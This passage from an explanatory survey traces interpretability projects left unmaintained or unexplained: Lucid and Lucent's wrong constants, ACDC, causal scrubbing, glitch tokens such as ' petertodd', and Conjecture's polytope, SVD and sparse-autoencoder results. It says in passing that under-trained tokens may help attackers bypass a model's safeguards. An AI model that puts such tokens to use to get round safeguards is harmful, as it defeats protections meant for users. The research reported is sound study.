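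That dependence on TensorFlow did the most damage. In TensorFlow 1, a program first describes a whole calculation and then runs it. TensorFlow 2, released in 2019, runs each operation as it comes, and Lucid's developers never adapted the library. According to the README, Colab users had to add a line switching back to version 1, which could work only while Colab offered that version. The final release also requires Python 3.7, and anyone visualising a new model would first have had to get it into TensorFlow 1. Nanda advised newcomers, "don't bother learning that!"

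Snyk's *lucid*, a page of package statistics, dates the last release, version 0.3.10, to 19 March 2021 and lists 76 open issues and nine open pull requests. Ecosyste.ms, which collects data on open-source projects, records a later change to the repository in February 2023. The owner had archived the repository by January 2025, probably after that change. People were still downloading the package more than four years after the last release, when Ecosyste.ms' *lucid* counted 398 downloads in one month and 126 repositories that depend on it. Automatic copying inflates download counts, so the number of people who downloaded it is surely lower.

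None of the developers seems to have explained why the releases stopped. The likely reasons are that they moved to new jobs and that language models became the more urgent subject. Nanda gave the second reason for the field as a whole, arguing that language models were much more likely than image models to be at the core of a transformative AI system. The README didn't include either reason. It had a disclaimer about support and the words "not currently supporting tensorflow 2", which would lead a reader to expect that TensorFlow 2 support might come.

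### Lucent and the wrong constants

While Lucid was still active, Lim Swee Kiat began porting it to PyTorch, the rival to TensorFlow that most researchers now use. The port is called Lucent. piwheels' *torch-lucent* lists its first release on 21 May 2020 and its latest, 0.1.8, on 1 May 2021, six weeks after Lucid's last release. Lieberum developed the library further and wrote its manual, where *Welcome to Lucent's documentation!* still describes the project as "under active development". But *PyTorch + Lucid = Lucent*, a fork intended for teaching, says that Lucent "seems to be abandoned" and no longer ran on Colab, apparently because of newer versions of PyTorch and an image-processing package.

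Users could at least see that failure. Liv Gorton, a researcher at a start-up called Cellware Labs, found one that gave no error message. As Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, explains, it was important to study exactly the same network as Olah's group, so Gorton compared Lucent's copy with the original. They behaved differently. InceptionV1 has two layers that scale down each activation aᵢ according to the activations around it:

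bᵢ = aᵢ / (k + α Σ aⱼ²)^β

PyTorch's version of this layer divides α by the number of neighbours, here 10, and TensorFlow's doesn't, so anyone copying the network into PyTorch has to multiply the original α of 0.0001 by 10. Lucent had the wrong values for both α and k. Its copy still worked as an image classifier. But when Gorton repeated one of the Circuits group's tests, which measures how neurons respond to artificial curves at every angle, the plots looked very different from the group's and matched only after the constants were corrected.

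Gorton, under the username liv0617 (2024), sent Lim the correction in May 2024 in the pull request *fix parameters for LocalResponseNorm0 and LocalResponseNorm1*. Lim replied that he hadn't worked on Lucent "for a long time now" and asked for a small example to test the change. Gorton answered that a rigorous test would need a PyTorch copy that people already trusted, and there wasn't one. The pull request was still open in a later copy of the page. Ecosyste.ms' *Lucent* records a change to the repository in March 2025, by Lim or someone else with access, but for most purposes Lucent is unmaintained. Gorton keeps a separate fork with other repairs, listed in liv0617's *Lucent*, including one that makes a default setting match Lucid's again.

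Lucent's error may have reached published results. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) uses Lucent for its feature visualisations and mentions no correction to the network. Bozoukov may have corrected it without saying so, or loaded the model from elsewhere.

### Microscope and the Distill hiatus

Running Lucid on every neuron of a network could take hundreds of hours on a graphics chip. In April 2020, OpenAI put the results online as Microscope, a website with pictures for every significant layer and neuron of eight or nine image networks (the announcement gives both numbers). Each neuron had its own web address, so a researcher who claimed that a neuron detected cars by combining a wheel detector with a window detector could link to all three, and a sceptic could look at them within seconds. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI thought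 the site's main value was in providing "persistent, shared artifacts" for long-term comparison.

Microscope's developers planned to add more models and techniques within months. Nanda was still recommending it in early 2023, but the launch announcement has no later note on the site's status, and it isn't clear whether anyone at OpenAI still maintains it. The site shows finished pictures and doesn't need a working copy of Lucid, so it can outlast the library, but it can't incorporate anything new. Bozoukov cited Microscope as the kind of display someone should build for SAE features.

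Distill, the journal that published the Circuits articles, stopped in the same year as Lucid, and its editors did explain why. It specialised in interactive explanations of machine learning, and volunteers ran it alongside their jobs. By its own count, it had more than a million readers in its first year or so, and its papers averaged 23 citations (Distill, 2018). On 2 July 2021 the editors published a statement, which Olah and three others had drafted, announcing a one-year hiatus that they might extend indefinitely.

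Burnout was the immediate cause. Distill (2021) described editors spending 50 hours or more improving some of the early articles, then having to accept or reject work they had helped to write. The editors had also lost faith in their plan for Distill, which was to make unusual formats count as real publications. After four years, they believed that open-minded institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared, and that conservative ones weren't persuaded. They expected most authors to do better by publishing on their own websites.

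The editors considered looking for successors but decided against it, because they thought much of Distill's value lay in an idiosyncratic vision that new people might dilute. They also worried that a half-hearted Distill might keep somebody else from starting something better. Similarly, a library described in its manual as under active development can discourage people from writing a replacement, even if nobody has touched it for years.

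### What moved to Anthropic and what stayed behind

Olah and Shan Carter, who had worked on both Lucid and Microscope, later co-wrote Anthropic interpretability papers. The team published them on a website, the Transformer Circuits Thread, named after the "Thread: Circuits" in Distill. Distill's editors had recommended this kind of self-publication.

They took their central idea, the circuit, with them. In the Distill articles, a circuit was a piece of the network drawn as a graph, with neurons or combinations of neurons as nodes and the weights between them as edges. Anthropic's researchers looked for circuits in transformers, the type of network behind language models. They also worked on the biggest obstacle from the earlier work, which was that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Olah's group had suspected that networks represent more features than they have neurons by spreading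 each feature over many neurons. Anthropic studied this directly in 2022, under the name superposition, and in 2023 used SAEs to separate the features. By 2025 its researchers were drawing circuits made of such features, and Anthropic released the tools for doing so.

Researchers did not follow up most of the findings about image networks. Nanda called the findings some of the main evidence that anyone could reverse-engineer a network at all, but added that very few people had worked on them and that they left many "dangling threads". The open questions include whether someone could write other circuits by hand, as the group had done for curves, whether later layers contain families of related neurons, such as detectors for left-facing and right-facing dogs, and whether a different image network contains the same circuits.

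Two researchers outside the original group have since continued some of this work. Gorton trained SAEs on the first five layers that the Circuits authors had studied. The known curve detectors left gaps at some angles, and Gorton found SAE features that filled several of them. Gorton also examined a neuron that responds to curves in two very different directions. The SAE split it mainly into two ordinary curve detectors and a leftover feature that responded to both directions. The leftover feature shrank as Gorton increased the penalty on active features, which suggests that it was a flaw of the SAE and that the neuron combined two separate curve detectors.

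Bozoukov followed up a finding called branch specialisation. Most layers of InceptionV1 consist of parallel branches that process patches of different sizes, and Olah's group had noticed that curve detectors gather in one branch of an early layer. Gorton found the same pattern with SAEs, with up to 80% of a feature's positive weight in that branch. Bozoukov examined the same type of branch in five later layers. It specialised in complex geometric shapes in the first and in animals in the other four, moving from poses to particular kinds of dog. In at least one of the layers, colours gathered in a different branch. The evidence for these later layers is weaker, because Bozoukov treats a feature with about 40% of its weight in a branch as specialised without saying what share an evenly spread feature would have. Gorton had already warned that the threshold for specialisation was unclear.

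The finding about curves is no longer orphaned, although it received little attention for about three years. Both follow-ups are short collections of examples by single authors, and Gorton described one of them as "a very early report". The method for hand-writing circuits has received less follow-up.

### ACDC: an algorithm its own author improved on

In 2023 Arthur Conmy and four colleagues published ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), which automates part of the slow work of finding circuits in a language model. It treats the model as a graph whose edges carry information from one component to another, and works backwards from the output. At each edge it patches in the activation from a different, "corrupted" prompt. If this changes the model's predictions by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC deletes the edge; otherwise it keeps it. The remaining edges form the proposed circuit. In GPT-2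 Small, for a task that involves comparing years, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

The ACDC repository accompanies *Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023), and its README lists the commands that produced the data for the plots and the notebooks that drew them. The "mostly finished" to-do list in the README includes unticked experiments on single neurons, tests skipped as outdated, and nine tests, with a question mark beside them, that also failed on the main version of TransformerLens. The repository has no retirement notice and no date from which a visitor could judge whether anyone still works on it. Because ACDC relies on HookedTransformer, it will also be stuck on an old release of TransformerLens unless somebody converts it.

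This matters less than it might, because better methods arrived quickly. ACDC has to run the model again for each edge it tests. Attribution patching estimates the effect of every edge at once, as

effect ≈ (a_corrupted − a_clean) · ∂L/∂a

where a is the activation that an edge carries and L measures performance on the task. This takes two forward runs and one backward run, however many edges there are. Conmy was a co-author of the 2024 paper showing that attribution patching outperformed ACDC. In Bau Lab's *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, a set of course notes, one contributor got relatively poor results from ACDC and credited its fame to the framing: people can automate the search for circuits, and can score the algorithms against circuits that they already know.

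Others have rebuilt the software too. A developer called Phylliida wrote an alternative version of *ACDC* that also handles Mamba, a different type of language model. Ecosyste.ms listed ten releases of Auto-circuit, a general library for this kind of search. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, a library for circuits made of features, which works on models with up to 14 billion weights. They reported that many researchers used SAEs but few assembled the features into circuits, and they blamed complicated tools scattered over several libraries. They had an interest in promoting their own library, but their complaint fits the history of ACDC, where each improvement came with another repository.

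### Causal scrubbing: a test for explanations

Redwood Research, a non-profit in Berkeley, published causal scrubbing in late 2022. It tests an explanation that somebody has already proposed. Suppose a researcher believes that one component of a model only registers whether a bracket is open. Then its activation should be interchangeable with the one from any other text in which a bracket is open. As *Causal scrubbing* sets out, the procedure starts at the output, works back through the network, and makes every swap that the explanation permits. If the explanation is right, performance shouldn't change. A usual score is the share of performance that survives:

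(L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model)

where L is the model's error, and L_random is the error when its outputs are shuffled between inputs. An explanation under which everything matters permits no swaps and scores 100%, so a good score means little unless the explanation is also specific.

Redwood Research applied causal scrubbing to a small language model that continues repeated sequences, and to a model that checks whether brackets balance. By 2023, two of the report's authors had left, and the organisation, which had been through several rounds of layoffs, was changing its research agenda again. Redwood has since become better known for work on controlling untrusted AI systems. The public record documents the method and the people, but not when anyone last worked on the code or whether a particular library replaced it, so any link between the departures and the state of the code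 is a guess. Nanda proposed using causal scrubbing to test the account of InceptionV1's curve circuits, and rated this among the hardest problems on the list, partly because precisely controlled images are much harder to make than controlled sentences.

### When a frozen repository is enough

Many researchers regard the code behind a paper as disposable. Lucid's developers came close to this view when they described it as "research code, not production code" and did not guarantee that it would work for anyone else. There are good reasons for this view, since most repositories never attract many users and upkeep takes time away from new ideas. If Conmy had spent 2024 polishing ACDC, it would have been more reliable but still slower than the alternatives.

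A frozen repository is usually enough to reproduce a figure, provided the authors also keep the data, the model's weights and a list of exact software versions. It can even be better than a maintained one. Gorton could find Lucent's mistake because the original InceptionV1 file was still available, unchanged, with the right constants. But Lucid's one-click notebooks depended on Colab, which Google kept updating. They would have lasted longer if the developers had also packaged the old versions of Python and TensorFlow for people to run themselves.

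The defence fails for a method that other people have to build on. Someone who wants to try feature visualisation on a newer image network needs code that runs with current software and a maintainer to merge corrections. Without a maintainer, each user repairs their own copy. Gorton's fork and the teaching fork fix different problems in Lucent, and anyone who installs the official package gets neither set of fixes.

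Researchers often can't know in advance which kind of code they are writing. Lucid, for example, began as a companion to a single article. But researchers can still tell users when they stop maintaining their code. It would have taken a few minutes to add a line to Lucid's README pointing to Lucent, and one to Lucent's README pointing to Gorton's correction.

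## Glitch tokens: a finding taken up by industry, with a part left unexplained

Gorton could check Lucent against the original InceptionV1 file, but researchers who study a model on a company's servers have no copy of it. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-3 models in January 2024, small-team researchers studying glitch tokens in those models could no longer run tests on them.

Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins, fellows of the MATS mentoring programme, reported in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (2023) that GPT-2 and GPT-3 models couldn't repeat certain strings, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp". The models evaded the request, produced unrelated words or insulted the user. These strings became known as glitch tokens. Engineers have since worked out where they come from and how to find them in other models. But there is still no tested explanation for why some of them repeatedly evoked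 the same themes.

### Tokens and embeddings

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens from a fixed list of words, parts of words and symbols. GPT-2 and GPT-3 share a list of 50,257 tokens. Developers usually make such a list by byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a sample of text, adding each merged pair to the list until it is full. Common words end up as single tokens, often with the preceding space included, which is why the token " SolidGoldMagikarp" begins with a space.

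The model then looks up each token in a table. Row Eᵢ of the table is the embedding of token i, a list of 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 in GPT-J, an open model with the same token list. Training adjusts these numbers, and tokens with related meanings end up close together. If a token hardly ever appears in the training text, the model has almost nothing to learn its row from.

### The tokens nearest the centre

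Rumbelow and Watkins found glitch tokens while working on a method they called prompt generation. It adapts feature visualisation to language by searching for the input that maximises the probability of a chosen next word. Tokens can't change gradually as pixels can, so the method adjusts embeddings and keeps pulling them back towards those of real tokens.

This works only if nearby embeddings have related meanings. To check, the two researchers grouped the embeddings with k-means, which divides points into k clusters around k centres. They looked up the token nearest to each centre, expecting it to show what the cluster was about. But the same few tokens, including " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint", came up repeatedly, and they rarely belonged to the cluster whose centre they were nearest to.

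Many glitch tokens have embeddings among the closest to the average of all 50,257 embeddings. In GPT-J, " SolidGoldMagikarp" is 0.063 from this average, while most tokens are about 1 away, according to *′ petertodd’’s last stand* (Watkins, 2024). The researchers had first guessed, wrongly, that these tokens had the smallest embeddings.

Rumbelow and Watkins found little when they searched the web for the strings, so they asked ChatGPT, which responded that " SolidGoldMagikarp" was the word "distribute". They then switched to davinci-instruct-beta, a GPT-3 model tuned to follow instructions, because it let them set the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. At temperature 0, the model should always pick the most probable token and so give the same answer each time. They tried twelve wordings of a request to repeat a string. The outputs included claims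 that the model couldn't hear, spellings of other words and, for "StreamerBot", "You're a jerk." Some outputs changed from run to run even at temperature 0. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that several next tokens were almost equally probable, so tiny rounding errors determined which one the model picked.

The researchers then tested all 50,257 tokens. Davinci-instruct-beta repeated all but a few thousand correctly. They gave the rest to ChatGPT in batches of 50, and it failed to repeat 374 correctly. Of these, 241 were fragments that ChatGPT completed, such as "ysics", which it repeated as "physics". The other 133 made the models stall, hallucinate or produce sinister output, and later additions brought the list to 141. The researchers warned that some tokens were stranger than others and that the list wasn't definitive.

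### Why the tokens exist

In Rumbelow and Watkins's partial explanation, OpenAI had built the token list from scraped web pages but trained the models on more carefully selected text. Many of the strings appeared to come from online shops, game logs and Reddit threads. For example, " davidjl" probably comes from the Reddit user davidjl123, who had made 163,477 posts in a forum devoted to counting, according to Willison's *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*. That is enough posts for a name to get its own token. If the selection then removed those pages, the model would have a token that almost never appeared in its training text.

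The best evidence for this came a year later from Cohere, a company that develops language models. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) compared models that share a tokenizer. It confirmed only 10 under-trained tokens in GPT-NeoX, whose tokenizer was built from the same text used to train the model, but 178 in OLMo, which uses the same tokenizer and was trained on different text. Land and Bartolo also traced some of StarCoder2's tokens to their source, because its developers had published the tokenizer's training data. Several long tokens came from a single document that repeated "Lorem ipsum" to show how long a Java variable name can be.

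### Detecting under-trained tokens

Land and Bartolo wanted a method that would work on any model with public weights, and theirs starts with the traces that training leaves in the embeddings. Most models have one table for reading tokens and another for scoring possible next tokens. The training text changes a row of the first table only when that row's token appears. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at every step. The row of a token that never appears therefore drifts towards zero with weight decay, or stays at its small starting value without it, so a low norm |Eᵢ| is a warning sign.

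Some models, including GPT-2 and Gemma, use one table for both jobs, and there the scoring side matters more. At every step, training lowers the scores of the tokens that would have been wrong, so tokens that are never right all get pushed in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo average the rows of some tokens that they know to be unused, call the result u, and compute for every token i

distance = 1 − (Eᵢ · u) / (|Eᵢ| |u|)

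A distance near zero means that the token's row points the same way as the rows of the unused tokens. This shared push may also explain why glitch tokens cluster together in GPT-2, which Rumbelow and Watkins had no good argument for. In the largest GPT-2, they had found the cluster far from the average instead of close to it.

These indicators only rank candidates. To verify them, Land and Bartolo put each token in the top 2% into repetitive prompts in which a normal token would be very likely to come next. They confirmed a token as under-trained if the model never gave it a probability of 1% or more. On OLMo, they also tested nearly the whole list and confirmed 191 tokens. The top 2% contained 175 of these, so testing only that group would have missed about one in twelve. OLMo's developers supplied counts of each token in the training data, which agreed closely with the indicators.

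Land and Bartolo tested 24 models and found such tokens in all of them, from 6 in Jamba to 3,161 in Gemma 2B. The counts total about 11,200, although related models share many of the same tokens.

| Model | Tokenizer | Tokens tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2's | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2's | 999 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Built from the model's own training text | 993 | 10 |
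| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX's | 993 | 178 |
| Llama 3 70B | GPT-4's, extended | 2,540 | 462 |
| Qwen1.5 72B Chat | GPT-4's, extended | 2,968 | 2,047 |

The most famous glitch token, " SolidGoldMagikarp", passed the test in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2. This is probably because the developers of GPT-J and Phi-2 reused GPT-2's tokenizer but trained their models on text less similar to the sample used to build it.

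The work led to repairs. Google's Gemma team released a fix for tokens that its tokenizer could never produce. Land and Bartolo found over 1,400 such tokens, all emojis, in Cohere's own Command R models. They also traced some odd flag symbols in those models to a widely available program for processing Wikipedia pages and submitted a fix, which has been released. They advise developers of new models to prepare text the same way for the tokenizer and the model, and to check for under-trained tokens after a small trial run, before paying for the full one.

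Replacing a tokenizer doesn't necessarily eliminate glitch tokens, as OpenAI's models show. On 14 February 2023, soon after the finding became widely known, ChatGPT began to repeat the strings correctly. Rumbelow and Watkins assumed OpenAI had patched it. Watkins later thought it more likely that the company had switched to a model with a new list of about 100,000 tokens, which would have had the same effect. In June 2023 Willison noted that GPT-4 still misread " davidjl" as "jndl" or "JDL". Land and Bartolo found that every OpenAI model before GPT-4o mishandled many tokens from the new list. They also found that GPT-4o, which has another list, had problem tokens apparently taken from Chinese advertisements.

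People have continued to study glitch tokens. Rumbelow and Watkins's original post is linked in a January 2025 post on anomalous tokens in the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and r1, a September 2025 post on what OpenAI's gpt-oss leaks about its training data, and a June 2026 comment. MATS's entry for the work, under Cooper and Watkins (Rumbelow has also used the name Cooper), shows only 18 citations, but more than 60 posts and comments on LessWrong and its sister forums link to the original.

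### What " petertodd" and " Leilan" evoked

Under-training explains why a model would answer strangely, but it doesn't predict what the answers will be about. Watkins spent most of 2023 on that question. The token " petertodd" matches the name of a Bitcoin developer, though Watkins stressed that his post, *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon* (2023), was not about any real person. For each of various stories, he asked davinci-instruct-beta 250 times which character was most closely related to the token. The most frequent answers were Satan for the Bible (75), Sauron for *The Lord of the Rings* (78), Voldemort for *Harry Potter* (89) and the Master for *Doctor Who* (151). Watkins gave no matching counts for another token, so these figures can't show how often the model would pick a villain for any unfamiliar name.

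Other tests had controls. When Watkins asked text-davinci-003, a later GPT-3 model, what you get if you cross " petertodd" with language, about 35% of the answers mentioned AI. The figure was about 4% for the invented name "petertogg" and 6% for " gmaxwell", a glitch token that comes from another Bitcoin developer. The " gmaxwell" comparison is the most informative because it suggests that neither under-training nor a link with Bitcoin was enough to produce the AI theme.

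The token " Leilan" is the name of a fire dragon in *Puzzle & Dragons*, a Japanese mobile game. Watkins had three GPT-3 models complete "Leilan is the archetype of" 500 times each. The word "goddess" appeared in 93% of the completions from text-davinci-003, 67% from davinci-instruct-beta and 43% from the base model, davinci. Many described a mother goddess of Mesopotamia, although no traditional mythology has a goddess called Leilan. Watkins suggested that the name appeared in the models' training data mainly in writing about Tell Leilan, an archaeological site in Syria, where it would have appeared near the names of real goddesses.

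The two tokens were also connected. When asked 2,000 times for a poem about " petertodd", text-davinci-003 mentioned " Leilan" in 1,042 poems and " petertodd" in 12. Just before the models became unavailable, Watkins tried 4,608 variants of the request, asking for jokes, prayers and customer complaints in tones from polite to threatening. " Skydragon", another name from the game, and " Leilan" were still the most likely substitutes. He had no explanation for this pattern, but tentatively suggested that GPT-3 had learned directions in its embedding space for something like a trickster and a mother goddess, and that the under-trained tokens " petertodd" and " Leilan" happened to lie close to them.

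### The withdrawal of GPT-3

According to Watkins, OpenAI shut down all the GPT-3 models on 4 January 2024, some months after announcing the date. OpenAI had never published their weights, so independent researchers couldn't keep a copy.

The evidence had begun to change even before that. In early 2023, davinci-instruct-beta answered one string of question marks and hyphens with the same insult every time. By the end of the year it did so in about 3% of runs, and in the rest it repeated the string, which Watkins had believed it couldn't do. He didn't know why OpenAI would have altered a model it was about to retire. The YouTuber Rob Miles had demonstrated the original behaviour in a video. At least one person online had suggested that Rumbelow and Watkins made up their results. That hadn't worried Watkins while anyone could run the prompts, but now he made screen recordings.

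Open models can replace GPT-3 for part of this research. GPT-2 and GPT-J share GPT-3's token list, so anyone can still examine the clusters and embeddings and test whether those models can repeat the strings. But Watkins reported that neither has enough layers to show the themes reliably, and the base version of GPT-4 wasn't available to study. He asked OpenAI to restore some research access to GPT-3 and release its embedding table, which would have let researchers check his hypothesis about directions.

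Watkins saved his outputs, typically 250 completions for each prompt, so other people can recount them or look for themes he missed, but they can't run new prompts. The villain counts, for instance, have to be compared with answers to the same question about " gmaxwell" or a made-up name. If the saved files don't include those answers, independent researchers can no longer get them.

### What the authors did next

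Rumbelow kept working on the method that had led to the discovery. In March 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund gave her $195,000 to start Leap Laboratories, which planned to build interpretability tools for any type of model. Bergal and colleagues record that the fund's evaluator was enthusiastic mainly because of the glitch token work, and said that interpretability findings were easy to verify and replicate. Findings that depended on GPT-3 remained so for only another ten months.

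Watkins followed up the anomalies by studying how GPT-3 spells words that it sees only as whole tokens. Then, with Joseph Bloom, who later released SAELens, he trained linear probes that identified a token's first letter from its GPT-J embedding with over 97% accuracy. He also asked GPT-J to define points in embedding space where there is no token. In his January 2024 post, he credits the Long-Term Future Fund without giving an amount. The fund's list of grants up to April 2023 has none in his name, though it could have supported him later or anonymously. During the following year, the fund became stricter about interpretability grants because other funders and employers had become more interested in the field, as Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) report in *May 2023 to March 2024*. There is no sign that this ended the research on " petertodd". Watkins called the shutdown an "abrupt termination"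 of that work.

The engineering problem suited a company like Cohere. Under-trained tokens waste space in the vocabulary, can break a customer's application and may help attackers bypass a model's safeguards. Land and Bartolo could count them, test their method on public weights and send other developers a fix. Explaining the themes would have brought nobody a comparable reward, because OpenAI had already replaced the models, there was no agreed measure of success, and a good explanation wouldn't have improved a product.

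### Whether the themes deserved more work

One can reasonably argue that the unexplained part was only a curiosity. A reviewer on the post's LessWrong page wrote that the mechanism was now understood, and that the replies were surreal because training had left these tokens attached to "more or less random features". If that is right, " petertodd" could just as easily have evoked gardening, and a catalogue of its associations describes an accident in one family of obsolete models. Watkins also chose some prompts that invited drama, such as an interview with a deity, and picked striking replies to quote. He wrote that he was not presenting his ideas about archetypes as a serious alignment strategy.

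The reviewer's explanation is incomplete. A random association might account for one odd answer, but " petertodd" produced related answers to many different questions, and in some tests it differed sharply from a similar glitch token. The more general question is how much a model can come to associate with a word it has seen only a few times. The answer would matter for any current model.

Researchers could study this without GPT-3. OLMo's training text is public, so they could choose tokens that occur only a handful of times, read every passage containing them, and ask the model Watkins's questions with proper controls. If the answers matched the passages, the model would have learned the themes from those few examples. If tokens that never occur also had stable themes, his idea about directions would deserve another look. OLMo has seven billion weights and may be too small to show the effect.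 Llama 3 70B, which is ten times larger and has 462 confirmed tokens, would be a good second test, although its training text isn't public. The experiment would be cheap and a better use of time than trying to reconstruct what " petertodd" represented in GPT-3.

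## Three interpretability results from one team at Conjecture in late 2022

A few researchers at Conjecture, a start-up in London, produced three interpretability results in late 2022. Other people could test these results on small models, whereas continuing Watkins's work on " petertodd" required a model that OpenAI had withdrawn. The report on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) helped start a line of research that Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined. The other two results drew much less follow-up, although neither is clearly orphaned.

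Beren Millidge worked on all three results, and Lee Sharkey, Sid Black and Dan Braun each worked on two. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes neurons poor units for describing what a network does. The researchers tried a different replacement for neurons in each project.

### The polytope lens

Many researchers had already switched from studying single neurons to studying directions, which are particular combinations of neurons. If a feature is a direction, multiplying all the activations by a constant should make the feature stronger without changing what it means. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) showed in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* that the meaning can change. When they scaled up one layer's activations for a picture of a cougar, an image network classified it as a cheetah.

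The cause is the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero. A layer with weights W and offsets b computes

ReLU(Wx + b) = D(Wx + b)

where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. While the same neurons stay on, D is constant and the layer only multiplies and adds. Each neuron switches at a flat boundary in the space of inputs, so two neurons can divide that space into four regions, and thousands of neurons divide it into an astronomical number. The regions are called polytopes, the many-dimensional version of polygons. Neighbouring polytopes differ by one neuron, so the network transforms inputs from both in nearly the same way. Black and colleagues proposed that a feature is a group of nearby polytopes.

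The researchers tested whether small regions of activation space each have a single meaning, using GPT-2 Small and InceptionV1, the image network from the Circuits articles. Most of the clusters they found did have a single meaning, such as one type of animal or strings of DNA letters. They could even find such clusters from the lists of ones and zeros alone. But when they extracted 64 directions from a GPT-2 layer by a standard method, most of those also seemed to keep one meaning across many polytopes, which weakened the case for replacing directions.

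The researchers also expected more boundaries between pictures of different classes than between pictures of the same class. They measured

density = (neurons that differ between the two pictures) / (distance between their activations)

and found a small but statistically clear difference, which grew in later layers and was absent in an untrained network. Their last prediction was that scaling an activation would change its meaning where it crossed a dense band of boundaries. This was only partly right. They found a dense band about halfway between the activation and zero, but the classification also changed far beyond it, where there were few boundaries.

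A footnote mentions that PyTorch's InceptionV1 differs from the original network, which had no batch normalisation. Gorton later found a similar mismatch in Lucent.

Black and colleagues weren't sure whether the approach's benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The approach described a ReLU network exactly, but it didn't break the network into parts that a person could understand one at a time. They also had no explanation of how polytopes work in a transformer, where attention multiplies activations from different words together.

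### Singular vectors of weight matrices

Millidge and Black studied the weights instead of the activations. Singular value decomposition (SVD) is a standard way of writing any matrix as a sum of simple ones:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term in a weight matrix's singular value decomposition picks out one direction v in the input and writes one direction u to the output, with strength σ. The strongest terms come first. In their post on the method, Conjecture's researchers used the model's unembedding matrix to score every token against each singular vector that had as many dimensions as the model's word embeddings. The highest-scoring tokens for each vector form a readable list. In one attention head of GPT-2 Medium, the top tokens for one vector were words about fire, and reversing the vector's sign gave words about ice.

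The researchers then spent about six hours labelling 960 vectors by hand, 40 from each of the model's 24 MLP layers, which process each word separately. A vector passed if roughly 70–80% of its top tokens shared a theme. Most vectors in the later layers passed, and most in the first few layers failed. The strongest vector usually gave only very common words. Random matrices gave no themes.

They also had GPT-3 label the first 30 vectors in each MLP layer of three sizes of GPT-2. It typically rated 40–50% as interpretable in early layers and 80–90% in late ones. The researchers had found by hand that weaker vectors were less interpretable, but GPT-3's labels showed no such decline, which the post calls a "major inconsistency". GPT-3 also tended to invent themes for meaningless lists, and using a second prompt to check its answers only partly corrected this.

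Subtracting σuvᵀ from the matrix deletes that term. After a prompt that called for the word "fire", deleting the fire vector lowered that word's probability more than deleting other vectors did, and deleting the ice vector raised it. A single deletion rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, because the processing was spread over many layers.

One commenter pointed out that if two strengths σ are nearly equal, any rotation of their vectors fits the matrix almost equally well, so noise can mix the two. The researchers replotted the strengths and replied that they were far enough apart. Another commenter noted that SVD also finds readable themes in a table of how often words occur in documents. Readable themes are therefore weak evidence about what a model computes.

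The most serious limitation is that SVD can't return more vectors than the rank of the matrix, which is never larger than its number of rows or columns. If a network stores more features than that, SVD will miss some. A commenter suggested sparse coding, which has no such limit, and one of the researchers replied that they were already trying it "as a parallel project".

### Sparse autoencoders on toy data

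Sharkey, Braun and Millidge reported that project in mid-December 2022, in Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. Anthropic's recent work on superposition had suggested that a network holds many hidden features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers wanted to know whether a very simple method could recover them.

They used the simplest kind of SAE. It rebuilds the activations x as x̂ = Dc, where c lists the feature values, or coefficients, and each column of D is a candidate feature. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus the penalty, weighted by α:

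loss = |x − x̂|² + α Σc

The researchers fixed the length of every column at 1. Without that rule, the autoencoder could reduce the penalty just by making the columns longer and the coefficients smaller.

Nothing in this loss rewards finding the true features. To see whether the method found them anyway, the researchers made artificial data from features they had chosen themselves. They drew twice as many random directions as the data had dimensions, then built each data point from a few of them. Some directions appeared more often than others, and some tended to appear together. For each true feature g, they found the most similar learned feature d and averaged the similarities:

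score = average over g of max cos(g, d)

A score of 1 means perfect recovery. With a suitable α, the autoencoder recovered the features almost completely, even when it had up to eight times as many columns as it needed. The values of α that worked spanned nearly a factor of ten. The researchers had half expected the autoencoder to rebuild the data well using the wrong features.

With a real language model, nobody has a list of true features to compare against. The researchers therefore looked for signs of success that they could measure without one:

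- Columns that never activate should start to appear when the autoencoder has more columns than there are features.
- The loss should stay nearly flat over a range of α around the right value.
- Autoencoders of different sizes should learn the same features.

All three signs worked on the artificial data but were inconclusive on a six-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia. Even the largest autoencoder had no inactive columns, and autoencoders of different sizes often learned different features. The loss seemed flat over a wide range of α at some sizes, but it lacked the peaks that had marked the right settings on the artificial data. The researchers couldn't tell whether their autoencoders were too small, the training too short or the real data too noisy, or whether the model had no clean set of features to find.

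The team described the results as preliminary and incomplete but published them so that others could work on the problem in parallel. They didn't include their code.

In a later review under Conjecture's report, Sharkey listed some mistakes. The researchers had divided the penalty by the number of columns, so a bigger autoencoder got a weaker penalty for the same α. This probably explains at least part of their finding that bigger autoencoders needed a larger α. Sharkey also suspected that the language-model autoencoders were undertrained. He regretted the tentative estimate of more than 100,000 features in a model with 256-dimensional embeddings, because many readers had taken it too seriously.

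Another flaw is that the loss penalizes large coefficients, which pulls them below their true values. For example, if an autoencoder with one feature has to rebuild the number 2 and its loss is (2 − c)² + c, the best coefficient c is 1.5 instead of 2. Some of the newer types of SAE in the SAELens library avoid this.

### The replications and Anthropic's paper

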